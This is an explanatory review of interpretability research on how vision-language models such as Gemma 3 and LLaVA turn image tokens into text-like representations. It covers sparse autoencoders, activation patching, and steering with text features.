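# How image signals enter the language space of multimodal models: evidence from sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and interventions

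## How an image enters a language model, and what "fusion" can mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Assistants use VLMs to transcribe receipts, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model that writes the answer, and some mechanism that lets the language model use the vectors.

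The language model in a VLM usually learned from text before it received any images. It has one vector for each entry in its vocabulary, and the vectors that come from a photograph match none of them. Yet a VLM shown a photograph of a sea otter can produce the words "sea otter". Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, want to know how a model trained on text becomes able to use image vectors, at which layer this happens, and what route the image content takes to the answer. Their methods are hard to understand without knowing how an image passes through the model, so this section describes that first.

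### One image through Gemma 3 4B

Gemma 3 4B is an open-weight Google model with about four billion parameters. Its configuration is public, and interpretability researchers use it. For example, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran all the experiments in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* on it.

The vision encoder is a 400-million-parameter variant of SigLIP, which, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), was trained with a variation of the CLIP method to match images with their captions. It accepts only squares of 896 by 896 pixels, so the software first resizes every picture. The encoder cuts the square into 4,096 patches (64 per side), each 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colours). A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers, and 27 transformer layers refine these vectors by combining information from all the patches.

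The projector, a trained map, then converts the encoder's output into the language model's input. Processing all 4,096 vectors would be slow and take a lot of compute, so the projector averages blocks of 4 by 4 neighbours (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*, a walk-through for developers). This leaves a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 vectors. A linear projection then expands each one from 1,152 numbers to 2,560, the width of the language model. The results are the image tokens, which Google calls "soft tokens".

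Each image token nominally covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but the encoder's 27 layers have already mixed information across the whole picture. A token located on an otter's ear may well carry information about the water around it, so it is hard to check what a token represents by looking at its place in the image.

The change of width allows image vectors and word vectors to be placed in one sequence, which requires them to have the same dimensions. *PaliGemma* (2024), on an earlier Google model with a similar layout, gives this reason for its linear layer. Equal width does not guarantee that the vectors represent meaning in the same way, since two lists of 2,560 numbers can use those numbers entirely differently.

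The 256 image tokens now stand beside the vectors of the text prompt, and all of them pass through the same 34 layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Leaving out normalization, a layer does this to the vector x at position i:

x_i ← x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_n)_i
x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Attention can copy information from one position to another, while the MLP processes each position separately. After layer 34, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. So any information from the photograph that affects the answer has to move through attention from the image positions to the text positions, in one or more layers.

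Text tokens attend only to earlier tokens, whereas image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as Ji explains. Image tokens do not attend to later text, so if the image precedes the question, the 256 image tokens have the same states whether the question is about the animal or the weather. Any selection of relevant content must then happen when the text positions read from the image tokens.

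The other detail is the reach of each layer. The documentation of Google's Gemma library lists 29 layers with a sliding window of 1,024 tokens and five (the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th) that cover the whole context. One image and a short question fit inside the window. With a long text after the image, only those five layers connect the end of the prompt directly to the picture. (The same configuration has 8 attention heads per layer. Yang and colleagues give 34, which is the number of layers and looks like a slip.)

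### What training does to the image tokens

The wiring leaves open whether image tokens resemble text. Part of the answer lies in which components could change during training, and when.

Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe a common recipe in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*. They first trained only the projector, on about 2 million samples, and froze the weights of the encoder and the language model. The projector could therefore improve only by producing vectors that the existing language model already handled well. More data at this stage did not help. They then trained all three components on 62.8 million samples. The language model could now learn to process image tokens differently from text tokens, so properties from the first stage may not have survived.

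Gemma 3's encoder stayed frozen, but the training data included images from the start of pre-training, so the language model's layers could adapt to image tokens early. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) contrasts this frozen encoder with InternVL3's, which changed through joint training with the language model.

If image tokens resemble text, the cause could be the encoder (because SigLIP was trained with captions), the projector or the layers above. A result on one model does not carry over to another just because both have an encoder and a projector.

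### Two other designs

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) condenses each image into 64 visual tokens. It feeds them to a frozen language model through new cross-attention layers inserted between the existing layers, rather than placing them in the text sequence. In ordinary self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In the new layers, the queries come from the text, while the keys and values, which determine what the text can retrieve, come from the image. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α). Because α starts at zero, the new layers initially add nothing and the language model behaves exactly as before.

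Gated cross-attention is still in use. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) presents a model for live video whose language decoder has 48 layers. Thirty-six are self-attention layers from the text model Qwen3-8B, and 12, one in every four, are gated cross-attention layers. Each new video frame adds a placeholder and a few timestamp tokens to the text sequence, while the visual tokens stay outside it. As a result, MOSS-VL starts its answer 2.8 times sooner than Qwen3-VL-8B, which has the same language backbone but places image tokens in the sequence. The speedup rises to 5.1 times as the visual context grows.

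MOSS-VL is convenient for interpretability researchers because image content enters the text at only 12 known layers. They still have to determine by experiment which of those layers matter for a given answer.

Other developers train one model on both modalities from the start. Meta's Chameleon, as *MoMa* (2024) describes it, turns a 512 by 512 image into 1,024 discrete tokens from a codebook of 8,192 and learns to predict the next token, whether image or text. Even so, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Gate* that Chameleon keeps its representations of images and text separate. Across 10,000 image-caption pairs, they measured the cosine similarity between image vectors and text vectors at each layer (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). The median stayed below 0.10 at every layer in Chameleon, but rose with depth from about 0.2 to 0.5 in LLaVA, which joins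 a vision encoder to an existing language model.

The training schedule may not be the only cause, because Chameleon also generates images and its image tokenizer lacks the alignment with text that LLaVA's encoder has. The two modalities may also share some content despite a low cosine similarity, since a large constant offset between them can dominate the angle and mask smaller shared components. Still, training a model on images and text together clearly does not guarantee that it will form shared representations of them.

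The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a more recent model, has no vision encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, sends each through a single matrix of 35 million parameters, and adds information about the patch's position. The other Gemma 4 sizes keep frozen encoders. In the 12B model, the language model's own layers have to do the visual processing that SigLIP's 27 layers do in Gemma 3. Its image tokens are unlikely to resemble words when they enter the first layer, because one matrix multiplication can hardly turn the pixels of a dog into anything like the vector for "dog". Encoder-based models are still the dominant kind, though, according to An, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*.

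### "Fusion" and three better questions

Researchers usually call the joining of image and text "fusion" and describe it as "early", "mid" or "late". These labels are nearly useless for comparing papers, because different papers apply all three to the same basic design, in which a separate encoder's output joins the text before the language model. An and colleagues call this design late fusion and give LLaVA as an example. Aneja and colleagues call their own version mid-fusion, and *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) calls it early fusion.

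Papers also classify individual models differently. An and colleagues classify Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 as mid-fusion, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) classifies Qwen3-VL as late-fusion and Kimi K2.5 as early-fusion. They disagree because they use different criteria. "Early" can mean early in training, before the language model's first layer, or without a separate encoder.

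None of these labels names the layer at which an image becomes something like text, and in a projector model no wiring diagram could. The image tokens join the sequence before layer 1, but joining is only placing vectors side by side. All 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B can mix image and text by attention, and how much each of them does so depends on the trained weights and on the prompt. There is no component to point at and call the fusion layer. The question has to be split:

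1. Resemblance: at which layer do image tokens look like text to the model, in the sense that they use the same directions in the residual stream as text about the same thing?
2. Transfer: at which layer does their content move to text positions?
3. Last use: from which layer on does the answer no longer need the image tokens?

The answers can differ. Image tokens might resemble words at layer 5 while text positions begin to read from them at layer 15. Image tokens might also never resemble words. Their content could move in a purely visual form and turn into a word only at the last position, and the model would answer just as well. An object's colour and its place in the scene could also move at different depths, so transfer need not be a single event. The question of resemblance does not arise in this form for a cross-attention model such as MOSS-VL, because the language model's sequence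 contains no image tokens.

Two kinds of intervention give evidence about transfer and last use. An attention knockout zeroes the attention from one chosen set of positions to another, in all heads of selected layers. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that direct route at those layers. Activation patching runs a model on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the run the activations came from, they carry information that determines the answer.

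Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) give a clean example of a patch in *Counting Circuits*. They made 100 pairs of images showing black dots on white. The two images in a pair had the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, to count the dots. While it processed the three-dot image, they replaced the states of all image tokens at one layer with those from the five-dot run, and recorded how often the answer changed to "five". The answer changed at a high and stable rate when the patched layer was before layer 15. From layer 15 on, the effect dropped sharply, and replacing the state of the last prompt token became effective instead, peaking at layer 23.

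Che and colleagues locate the transfer in layers 15 to 22 for this task, which suggests that last use follows soon after. The experiment doesn't test resemblance, because a patch works equally well whether or not the copied states look like text. The task is also narrow, and transfer may happen at different layers when a model reads a street sign than when it counts dots.

Researchers compare these numbers between models of different sizes using relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. The handover in Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs from 15/28 to 22/28, or from 0.54 to 0.79. The same relative depths in Gemma 3 4B correspond to layers 18 to 27, but the handover there may occur at other layers. Some authors count layers from zero and others from one, which shifts the value by about 0.04 in a 28-layer model, so differences that small are not meaningful. Relative depth also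 leaves out the vision encoder. An image token at depth 0.1 has 27 layers of visual processing behind it in Gemma 3 but almost none in Gemma 4 12B.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Judging resemblance requires a way to interpret a vector of 2,560 numbers. Looking at the numbers one at a time does not help much, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction rather than its own coordinate and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. A feature is one of these directions, and ideally it represents a single concept.

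Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and the model needed three features. It could space them evenly around a circle:

- dog = (1, 0)
- snow = (−0.5, 0.87)
- stop sign = (−0.5, −0.87)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover such directions from the activations. Its encoder computes a code z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), with one entry per feature, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, a sum of feature directions weighted by the code, plus a bias. Training lowers the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i, where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the total activity in the code.

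In this example, the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec are the three directions above, the biases are zero, and λ = 0.1. An activation that contains only "dog", at strength 2, is x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns exactly (2, 0), so the loss of 0.2 comes entirely from the sparsity term.

If "dog" and "snow" are both present at strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43). The SAE activates the right two features, but only at half their strength, because the directions for dog and snow partly cancel each other. The squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35.

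A real SAE starts with random weights, and its dictionary contains several times more features than the activation has dimensions. It isn't given a list of concepts, so people or other models label the features afterwards by examining the inputs that activate them most. Instead of using the sparsity term, many researchers keep only the k largest entries of the code. Yang and colleagues do this with k = 48 in their transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate the computation of an MLP block instead of reconstructing an activation.

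The standard measure of quality is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a network that always returns the average activation scores 1.

An SAE trained only on text activations learns a dictionary of the directions that text uses. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether an image token resembles text by checking which features the token activates. But an SAE can encode any vector, including one unlike everything in its training data, and the active features will still have labels. A feature labelled "dog" that activates on a photograph of a dog is evidence of resemblance only if it doesn't activate on photographs without dogs. A high FVU would mean that most of what the image token carries lies outside the dictionary.

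## Reading image tokens with sparse autoencoders trained on text

The first evidence that a dictionary learned from text can also work on images was a side observation in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, using only text. The SAEs learned about 1, 4 and 34 million features from residual stream activations at the middle layer. One feature in the largest SAE is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Vietnamese and several other languages, and also on pictures of the bridge. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure are likewise active on both text and images.

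So such features exist, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are. Templeton and colleagues picked these four because they are easy to interpret. They checked the labels systematically on text, where Claude 3 Opus scored about 1,000 activations of each feature, and used the images as illustrations. They also looked at only one layer, so the experiment couldn't show at what depth image tokens begin to activate text features. Even for text, the dictionaries were incomplete. They explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU could be as high as 0.35.

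Anthropic's later work on visual features uses drawings made of text. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active on the eyes of faces drawn in ASCII art or SVG (a format in which code describes shapes), and on prose about eyes in several languages. An "@" activates it only when earlier lines have established a drawing, and an SVG circle only when it follows a larger circle for the face. When they steered Sonnet 4.5 against a "say smile" feature, the model drew a frown.

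They present these results as preliminary. The inputs contain no images, so the experiments don't test a vision encoder or a projector. They do show that the layers below the middle of the model can combine context to activate the same feature for inputs that share no words. Image tokens might activate text features in a similar way.

With open models, researchers can compare layers. In a work-in-progress post on the forum LessWrong, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues took existing SAEs for the first-generation text model Gemma 2B and applied them to a LLaVA-style VLM built on that model. They used pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. After discarding any feature that turned up more than 1,000 times overall, they looked for features shared by many pictures of the same class. For two classes, the table gives the label of the most widely shared feature at each layer and the number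 of pictures (out of 100) that shared it.

| Layer | Dolphins | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | Words describing weather (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

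The feature labels are nonsense at layer 0, but many fit the images by layers 10 and 12. At layer 12, the second most common feature for clouds, found in 89 pictures, is labelled "cloud computing". Photographs of the sky don't look like data centres, so if the label is right, the image tokens have come close to the word "cloud" in all its senses, not just to descriptions of the sky. The label could also be wrong.

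Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the SAE features. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, came close to the 0.85 that the vision encoder reaches without a language model. Features from layer 10 did better than those from layers 6 and 17. This shows that the features preserve information about the image, but their labels may still not fit, because a classifier can use a feature labelled "cooking recipes" to recognize dolphins as long as the feature is active on images of dolphins.

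A more basic problem is that LLaVA's training also changes the language model's weights. So the nonsense at layer 0 might mean that image tokens look nothing like text there, or that the SAE no longer fits the model.

### A language model that never changes

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, removed the second possibility by building their own VLM. They connected the vision encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with 26 layers, and froze both. They trained only a linear projector between the two, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. The encoder supplies 256 image tokens, which are placed right after the start marker of the input sequence.

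An SAE learns its dictionary of directions from the activations of one set of weights. If visual training changes those weights, the directions that represent concepts can move, and the dictionary then no longer matches them. If the language model is frozen, a given text produces exactly the same activations after visual training as before, and only the projector can adapt, as in the first training stage that Aneja and colleagues describe.

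The resulting VLM works, but not very well. On GQA, a test of questions about photographs, it answers 39.6% correctly, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model is larger and was adjusted during training.

Venhoff and colleagues then ran all image tokens through SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the model, and computed three measures. The first is the reconstruction error at layer l:

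E_l = (1/N) Σ_i ‖v_i − SAE_l(v_i)‖²

Here v_i is the state of image token i at that layer and N is the number of image tokens. The second is the share of the dictionary that is active on an average image token:

S_l = (1/d) · (1/N) Σ_i ‖z_l(v_i)‖₀

where z_l(v_i) is the SAE's code for the token, ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that aren't zero, and d is the number of features in the dictionary. If 80 of 16,000 features are active on a typical token, S_l is 0.005. The paper calls this quantity "sparsity", which is confusing, since a lower value means a sparser code.

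The third measure, the matching rate, concerns the labels. For each image and layer, the procedure is:

1. Encode all image tokens with the SAE for that layer.
2. Drop every feature that is active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text data behind the labels. Features that are active nearly everywhere rarely have a clear meaning.
3. Keep the three features with the strongest activation anywhere in the image.
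4. Ask GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matches something in the image.

The matching rate is the share of images for which the answer is yes. Venhoff and colleagues used 5,000 examples for the first two measures and 1,000 for the matching rate.

A text version of each example showed what normal values look like. It starts with "Consider the following information:", continues with the reference answer, which contains the visual facts in words, and ends with the question. Gemma processed this text without any image, and the same SAEs encoded the result.

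All three measures converge around layer 18, a relative depth of 0.69. In earlier layers, the SAEs reconstruct image tokens poorly and activate too many features, and the labels seldom fit. Around layer 18, the reconstruction error and the share of active features drop, and the matching rate rises steeply.

The language model's layers learned from text alone and did not change afterwards, so the projector cannot be solely responsible for making image tokens resemble text. It produces vectors that don't resemble text, and the language model's layers then bring them closer. Venhoff and colleagues infer that the encoder's output is poorly matched to the early layers, and they ask whether training could make the alignment happen in earlier layers.

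Image tokens in Gemma start to look like text surprisingly late. In the counting experiment by Che and colleagues, which used a different model, image content began to move to text positions at a relative depth of 0.54. If the timing in Gemma is at all similar, this movement starts before the image tokens look like text.

A late match could also reflect the model's next-token prediction. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including image positions, and its later layers prepare that prediction. Tarng and colleagues distinguish features that respond to a concept from features that make the model write its name. If the strongest features at layer 18 are of the second kind, the label "dog" only means that the model is more likely to write "dog" at that position, and the matching rate cannot show which kind they are.

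### How far to trust the curves

The reconstruction error is a raw squared error, so unlike the FVU, it depends on the length of the vectors. The toy SAE with features for dog, snow and stop sign reconstructed dog and snow together with a squared error of 0.25. If the activation and its reconstruction were both ten times as long, the error would be 25, even though the reconstruction would be proportionally just as good.

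A projector can produce vectors of any length. If Gemma's image tokens are longer than its word vectors, part of the large gap between image and text in the early layers reflects length rather than meaning. The active share isn't an independent check, because a feature becomes active only when its encoder output passes a threshold, and a longer vector pushes more features past their thresholds.

The drop around layer 18 is more trustworthy than the size of the early gap. The residual stream usually grows with depth, which by itself would raise the raw error. The drop therefore probably reflects better reconstruction, unless the image-token activations shrink there. Computing the FVU separately for image and text tokens at each layer would show whether the drop and the gap reflect reconstruction quality. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided the scale problem by rescaling all activations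 to a standard average length before training their SAEs.

The matching rate doesn't have this weakness, but it is lenient because one good label out of three is enough. If each label fits with probability p, independently of the other two, the matching rate is 1 − (1 − p)³, so labels that fit only 28% of the time give a rate of 0.63. The three features can also come from anywhere among the 256 image tokens, so a high rate is weak evidence about the average token. The filters can distort the rate too. They would remove a good feature for "person" if more than 5% of the images activated it, which is likely in a collection of everyday photographs.

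The text version of each example shows how high the rate can go. Testing the three labels from one image against a different image would provide a lower baseline, showing how often vague labels such as "outdoor activities" pass by chance. Chance alone can't easily explain the steep rise around layer 18, because the judge and filters are the same at every layer. But the absolute rate is uncertain, and it depends on labels written by another language model. LatentLens, a nearest-neighbour method, avoids such labels by comparing image tokens directly with vectors from text.

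The SAEs also don't quite match the language model. Gemma Scope trained them on the base model, Gemma-2-2b, but Venhoff and colleagues applied them to the instruction-tuned version, Gemma-2-2b-it. Their claim that the SAEs are "perfectly aligned" with the language model is therefore too strong. Freezing the language model kept visual training from changing it, but instruction tuning had already done so.

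The mismatch probably does little damage because it affects both sides of the comparison: the text versions of the examples went through the same instruction-tuned model. Chen and colleagues also tried an SAE trained on an instruction-tuned model at layer 12, with mixed results. Of the 100 pictures of clouds, 80 now shared a feature for the word "cloud", but 67 of the 100 pictures of boys shared one for political issues and personal beliefs.

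### The pattern holds in Gemma but not in LLaMA

Kravets, Li and colleagues repeated this training with more models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026). They paired three frozen language models (Gemma-2-2B-it, Gemma-2-9B-it and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct) with three frozen encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without captions) and I-JEPA (which learns by predicting missing parts of an image's representation).

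Both Gemma models again showed late convergence, with the matching rate rising in later layers for all three encoders. In Gemma, the encoder does not need to be trained on captions for image tokens to resemble text. Caption training could explain the resemblance with CLIP, but DINOv2 and I-JEPA never received captions, and their image tokens still came to activate fitting text features.

In LLaMA, the image tokens never converged. Their reconstruction error and active share stayed high throughout the network, and their matching rate stayed low. Yet with DINOv2, the model scored 41.0% on GQA, a test of questions about images, close to Gemma-2-2B's 43.5%. Both models scored 76.6% on POPE, which tests whether a VLM claims to see absent objects. A language model can apparently use image tokens that don't resemble text, at least by these SAE measures.

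Kravets and colleagues conclude that it is harder for a projector to map images into LLaMA's representation space, but one training recipe isn't enough to attribute the difference to the architecture. When they added a term to the training loss, LLaMA's GQA score with DINOv2 rose from 41.0% to 51.6%. A gain that large suggests that ordinary training had left this projector well short of what it could do, and a better-trained one might converge. The LLaMA SAEs also come from a different collection, with a different dictionary size, and may generalize less well to unusual vectors.

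### Training the resemblance in

The additional term is the core of the paper's method, VISTA. It penalizes image tokens that the text SAEs cannot reconstruct:

L = L_CE + (1/|M|) Σ_{l∈M} ‖SAE_l(v_l) − v_l‖²

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the answer, v_l is the image tokens at layer l, and M is the set of constrained layers. The language model and the SAEs stay frozen, so the projector must produce vectors that serve both goals. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers after trying several sets on DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B. Constraining more layers raised the matching rate up to a point, but constraining the first five kept benchmark scores closest to those of ordinary training.

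With this loss, image tokens match text tokens in reconstruction error and active share from the first layer on, in LLaMA as well. That was to be expected, since training directly minimized the error. The matching rate is more informative because it isn't part of the loss. Averaged over layers, it more than tripled for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, and LLaMA reached similar levels. It also held up on 500 sketches, paintings, clipart images and infographics, at 0.58 against 0.63 for images like those in training. (The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Venhoff and colleagues.)

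VISTA shows that a linear map can place image content among text features at the first layer with a modest loss of accuracy. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, GQA accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1%. The difference between pictures and words therefore does not make the late convergence in ordinary Gemma models inevitable. It happens instead because training on answers alone does not push the projector to produce text-like vectors early. But a fitting label on an image token in a VISTA model is not evidence that the same token would activate the same feature in an ordinary VLM.

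The constrained models do allow a test of whether a feature is active in the right part of the image. For 380 COCO photographs, Kravets and colleagues took the three strongest features at every layer and kept those whose labels named an object in the picture. They then checked whether the token where each feature was most active lay inside the box that human annotators had drawn around that object. The table gives the share of features for which it did.

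| Encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

The chance that a randomly picked token lands in the box equals the share of the image the box covers. If the box covers a fifth of the image, that chance is 0.2, so CLIP's score with Gemma-2-2B may be no better than chance. Kravets and colleagues attribute the low score to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image but does little to keep local details in place. Across all layers, the strongest activations in an image came from about five different tokens with CLIP, compared with about nine with DINOv2.

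A match in the earlier experiment with CLIP can therefore mean that the "cat" feature is active on some image token, quite possibly one that covers the curtain.

### Adding and subtracting text features in an image

A fitting label is only a correlation, so Kravets and colleagues changed the image tokens to test whether the model uses the feature. To remove a cat, they subtracted the text SAE's "cat" direction from the tokens that cover it. To replace it, they added the direction for another object. They made these edits in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of LLaMA, always with a coefficient of 10.

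In one example, the VLM described a cat on a couch with a pillow. After the replacement, it described a dog on a couch with a pillow. After the removal, it described a person on the couch in a white shirt and a red scarf, although there was no such person in the picture.

The test used 100 photographs, and a language model graded the descriptions. A description scored 0 if the change failed, 1 if it worked but added invented details, and 2 if it worked and the rest of the description matched the image. The table gives mean scores for Gemma-2-2B. "Ordinary" is the ablation, which applies the same procedure to a projector trained without the SAE loss.

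| Encoder | Removal, ordinary | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Replacing an object is a better test than removing it, because a removal is given at least one point whenever the object's name disappears, and damaging the tokens could be enough to cause that. In fact, 49 of the 100 removals with DINOv2 introduced invented details, such as the person with the scarf. A replacement succeeds only if a specific new word appears and the old one is gone. With DINOv2, this happened in 87 of 100 images when the SAE loss was used and in 3 when it was not.

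This large contrast may combine two effects. The projector can lower a raw squared error by making its vectors more like text or by making them shorter. A fixed step of 10 changes a short vector proportionally more than a long one, so if VISTA's image tokens are shorter, some of its advantage comes from stronger steering. Scaling the step to each token's length would show how much.

The ordinary projector failed the test in the first three layers, where image tokens in an ordinary Gemma model don't yet resemble text. This failure is consistent with the late convergence. It is an open question whether the same directions would work on its image tokens at layer 18.

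The SAE loss did not help CLIP with Gemma-2-2B, probably because the procedure changes only the tokens that cover the object, and with CLIP the object's content is mostly in other tokens. The results for Gemma-2-9B support this explanation, since CLIP's localization was much better there and its replacement score rose from 0.03 to 0.62. The paper's main gains, 35% for removal and 47% for replacement, are over methods that steer CLIP with SAEs trained on vision, so part of them may come from DINOv2 rather than from the text features.

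Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary VLM in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took the direction for "red" from an SAE for the text model Gemma-2-9B and added it at layer 20 to the image tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, a VLM built on that model. The image was a plain yellow-orange. As they increased the strength, the model's answer shifted to orange, which peaked at a strength of 50, and then to red, which dominated beyond 75.

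The step through orange suggests that the added vector combined with the colour already in the image tokens. If the vector only made the model write "red", one would expect the answer to skip orange. But the text direction for "red" may overlap with the one for "orange", which could also explain the step.

Their larger test is less convincing. They averaged SAE features related to spatial relations into one vector and added it to the image tokens while the VLM answered questions about where objects are. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points in Idefics3-8B, by 2.7 in PaliGemma2-3B and not at all in PaliGemma2-10B. The published scores are all consistent with a test set of 150 questions, in which case the largest gain would be only seven more correct answers. Idefics3 is built on LLaMA, so its gain is weak evidence that text directions can work on image tokens in that family too.

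These experiments can find only concepts that the text dictionary contains. Kravets and colleagues note that a rare visual concept may activate a broader, less precise feature, and a texture or spatial layout with no text feature would end up in the reconstruction error. For this reason, *Line of Sight* (2025) uses SAEs trained on text and image activations together.

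## Sparse autoencoders trained on images and text together

When an SAE is trained on a mixture of image and text tokens, some of its features are active only on image tokens, some only on text tokens, and some on both. Researchers can therefore measure how similar the image and text representations are at each layer by counting the features they share, rather than by checking how well a dictionary learned from text alone fits image tokens.

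The choice of training tokens affects what an SAE learns. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) took SAEs for a language model and trained them further on activations from the VLM built on it, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. One version was trained on text tokens only, another on image tokens only, and a third on the full sequence. All three started from the same dictionary, so the angle by which a feature's direction rotated shows how far the new activations moved it from the original language model. In early layers, the directions rotated more when the training included image tokens. This agrees with the late convergence that Venhoff and colleagues found, since image tokens in early layers would have to differ from text to rotate the directions so far.

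### Image classes as directions in LLaVA-NeXT

*Line of Sight*, by Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, is about LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which connects CLIP to the 32-layer language model Vicuna 7B. Visual training updated Vicuna's weights, unlike those of the frozen language models that Venhoff and colleagues studied.

Before training SAEs, Rajaram and colleagues checked whether single directions in the residual stream carry image content. For a given layer, they averaged the states of all image tokens and trained a linear probe, a classifier that only computes weighted sums, on the average to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet classes the picture belonged to. Probes at layers throughout the model did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the output of image encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

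A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the next experiment changed the image tokens. To turn a picture of class A into class B, they computed

v = mean(B) − mean(A)

where each mean is taken over the image tokens of many pictures of that class, and added a multiple of v to every image token at one layer. They did this for 50 random pairs of classes. GPT-4o-mini graded the resulting descriptions for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target class, and human raters largely agreed with its grades.

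The edits worked, and the model combined them with the rest of the picture. Steering a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic, which kept the scene outdoors. Steering an image of two lions towards "backpack" made it describe two people in lion costumes at medium strength and two people wearing backpacks at high strength.

Edits of the same size had less effect in later layers, possibly because the model no longer uses the image tokens there. To test this, Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the descriptions in early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12 (relative depth 0.38).

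That would put the last use of the image tokens well before the handover in Che and colleagues' counting experiment, which began at 0.54. However, the two experiments used different models, tasks and measures. Rajaram and colleagues scored how coherent the description was, and a description of the wrong picture can still be coherent. So the model might still need the image tokens after layer 12 for details such as the number of dots.

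They also tried to steer LLaVA-NeXT with directions taken from text. One version used the difference between the output vectors for the two class names, and the other used the states of the class names at the same layer. Neither did better than random vectors, though the colour experiment by Gan and colleagues showed that text directions don't fail in every VLM.

Rajaram and colleagues attribute the failure to image tokens taking on text features mainly in later layers, which the model doesn't use to describe the picture. If so, the tokens come to resemble text after the model has last used them, and this resemblance can't be how image content reaches the answer in this model. It may just be a by-product of running image tokens through layers that learned to process words.

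### Counting shared features layer by layer

*Line of Sight* trains SAEs on layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, of which an average of five are active per token. The training data consist of 1.5 billion tokens from 1.2 million captioned images, and each batch mixes image and text tokens. The loss has only the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, so it does not reward features for being active on both images and text.

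To measure overlap, Rajaram and colleagues drew features at random, apparently 25 per layer. For each feature, a human rater looked at images and texts that activated it to different degrees and described the two sets separately. The feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched:

overlap at a layer = features with matching descriptions / features examined

The overlap rose with depth. The paper shows the values only as a plot and describes the representations of the two modalities as "quite disjoint" but increasingly shared in deeper layers. With 25 features per layer, a single feature changes the overlap by four percentage points, and the standard error is ten points when the overlap is around one half. The sample is large enough to show a strong trend but not to identify the layer at which sharing begins.

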